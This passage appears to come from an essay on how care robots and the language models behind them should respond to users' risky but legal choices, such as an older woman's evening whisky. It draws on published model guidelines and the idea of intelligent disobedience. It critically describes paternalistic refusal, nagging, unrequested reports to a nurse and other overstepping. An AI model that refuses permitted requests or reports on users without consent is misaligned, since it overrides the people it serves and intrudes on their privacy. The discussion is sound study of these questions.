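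A guide dog is therefore a weak model for a robot that refuses Emma a whisky. The dog refuses because its handler's plan would defeat her own goal. Emma wants a whisky, and asking the robot is a good way to get one, so her plan passes the consistency check. The dog also notices a car that its handler can't see, whereas Emma already knows what her doctor thinks. Finally, the dog refuses only until the car has passed, but the robot's reason for refusing would still apply tomorrow because the whisky would be just as bad for her.

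A designer could still get the robot to refuse by adding Emma's health to the global objectives. Mirsky and Stone make some room for this, because their global objectives include the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Read strictly, this law would require the robot to prevent all whisky drinking and probably most skiing holidays. A designer can't determine from the five stages whether to include such an objective.

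But Mirsky and Stone also describe their robot guide as an extension of its handler's desires, which is a reason not to add objectives that the handler rejects. They contrast it with "AI rebel agents", a broader category from Coman and Aha that includes machines that disobey for motives unrelated or opposed to the user's. If Emma's robot refused her to protect its maker from lawsuits, it would be a rebel agent but not intelligently disobedient.

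The guide dog is a better model for other orders. Suppose Jack mustn't eat after midnight because he has a scan in the morning, but he forgets and orders a sandwich at 1 a.m. The robot should hold the order and remind him, because he wants the scan to go ahead. Emma's noon instruction is a harder case because drinking the whisky and staying sober are both her own objectives. The robot can detect the conflict, but it has no better goal of hers to appeal to, so it can only settle the conflict in whatever way she chose beforehand.

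### What developers tell their language models

Language models now run some conversational robots, so the rules developers write for these models can affect how a robot talks about whisky. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, compares a model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back when a request seems to be against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. This is close to stating a concern once and then complying. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without a lecture on ethics.

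OpenAI also bars its models from enforcing morality. They must keep to the tasks and limits agreed with the user, even when going further seems best for the user. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, a robot should not message Marie's nurse unless Marie has agreed.

In another example, a model watches someone cook over live video. It should stay silent if the cook leaves the pan on the stove and walks away, but speak up once black smoke is coming from the pan. A robot with this sense of timing would bother Marie much less about her leg. But OpenAI considers it overstepping for a model to call the police for a user worried about a stranger outside. A care robot has to be able to call an ambulance for an unconscious person, so its user and provider should agree on that when they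 install it.

OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for software, and three of them would work badly in Emma's house.

- Instructions from a developer, meaning the business that builds a product on the model, outrank the user's. OpenAI trusts that businesses with overly strict rules will lose customers. A person can change chatbots in a minute, but Emma can't easily replace her robot, especially if a hospital lent it to her.
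- When two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should do nothing. In a chat window this usually leaves the user free to look elsewhere. A robot that does nothing leaves Emma without her drink, and could leave Marie without water.
- A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. At nine, Emma could therefore cancel her noon instruction just by ordering a whisky. A maker who wanted to offer her the one-hour delay would have to store it as a setting that outranks what she says at nine.

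The first two could become serious together. OpenAI forbids its models to enable self-harm, and its examples are of suicidal users. If a robot's model also classed heavy drinking as self-harm, it might refuse Emma every evening, and no instruction from her or the robot's maker could override the refusal.

These details come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document that December and again in August 2026. Its summaries mention rules for teenagers, unsupported premises and clarity about what a model can do, but no change in how models should treat an adult's risky choices.

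Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to Emma's case. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude is supposed to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. That would give Marie's robot a reason to ask whether she wants it to fetch everything for her.

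A model doesn't always follow its written rules. When OpenAI tested its own models against the Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model would handle Emma's order correctly. A robot's maker would have to test that separately, with the request worded in many ways and with Emma both sober and drunk.

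### Signs that the robot is getting it wrong

Nagging is the easiest failure to detect. The robot's records will show whether it keeps repeating a suggestion Marie has refused when nothing has changed. She may also send the robot out of the room, switch it off or falsely say she has already walked. If she agrees only after the fourth request, the robot has probably worn her down rather than persuaded her.

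A robot may be reporting too much if the person receiving its alerts acts on few of them. If a nurse gets 40 alerts about Marie in a month and acts on two, the other 38 revealed details of Marie's private life for no purpose, and they may make the nurse slower to open an important one. It is also a bad sign if Marie first learns about a report from the nurse.

Unmet needs are harder to spot because they can look like success. If Marie's orders for water drop from five bottles a day to two after the robot starts suggesting walks, she may be going to the kitchen herself, or she may be going thirsty to avoid the conversation. Emma may order less whisky because she has chosen to drink less or because she has given up asking. Falls near the drinks cupboard would suggest she is trying to get the bottle herself.

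A robot can also do too little. Respecting Emma's choices is not a reason to say nothing when her drinking rises over a year from two glasses an evening to six, or to bring her whisky with a new medicine without checking whether they interact. People are unlikely to complain about a robot that does these things, so its maker could wrongly assume they are satisfied with it.

Convenience can also lead people to lose abilities, as professional carers warned in the focus groups. Draper and Sorell describe a similar risk with pills, where a robot that announces every dose may lead someone to rely on the announcement instead of their memory. A robot that monitors whether the person has taken the pill can stay quiet unless they forget. Monitoring collects more information about the person, but Draper and Sorell think it need not invade their privacy if they have agreed to the reminders and nobody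 else can see the data.

A robot could give Marie a similar chance by asking now and then which things she would like to keep fetching herself. If she says none, it should keep bringing the water, but she should know that she may lose the ability to get it herself.

To tell whether a robot discourages harmful habits without overstepping, someone has to ask the person how they get on with it, preferably when the robot is out of the room. Counting the drinks served and the complaints made is not enough.
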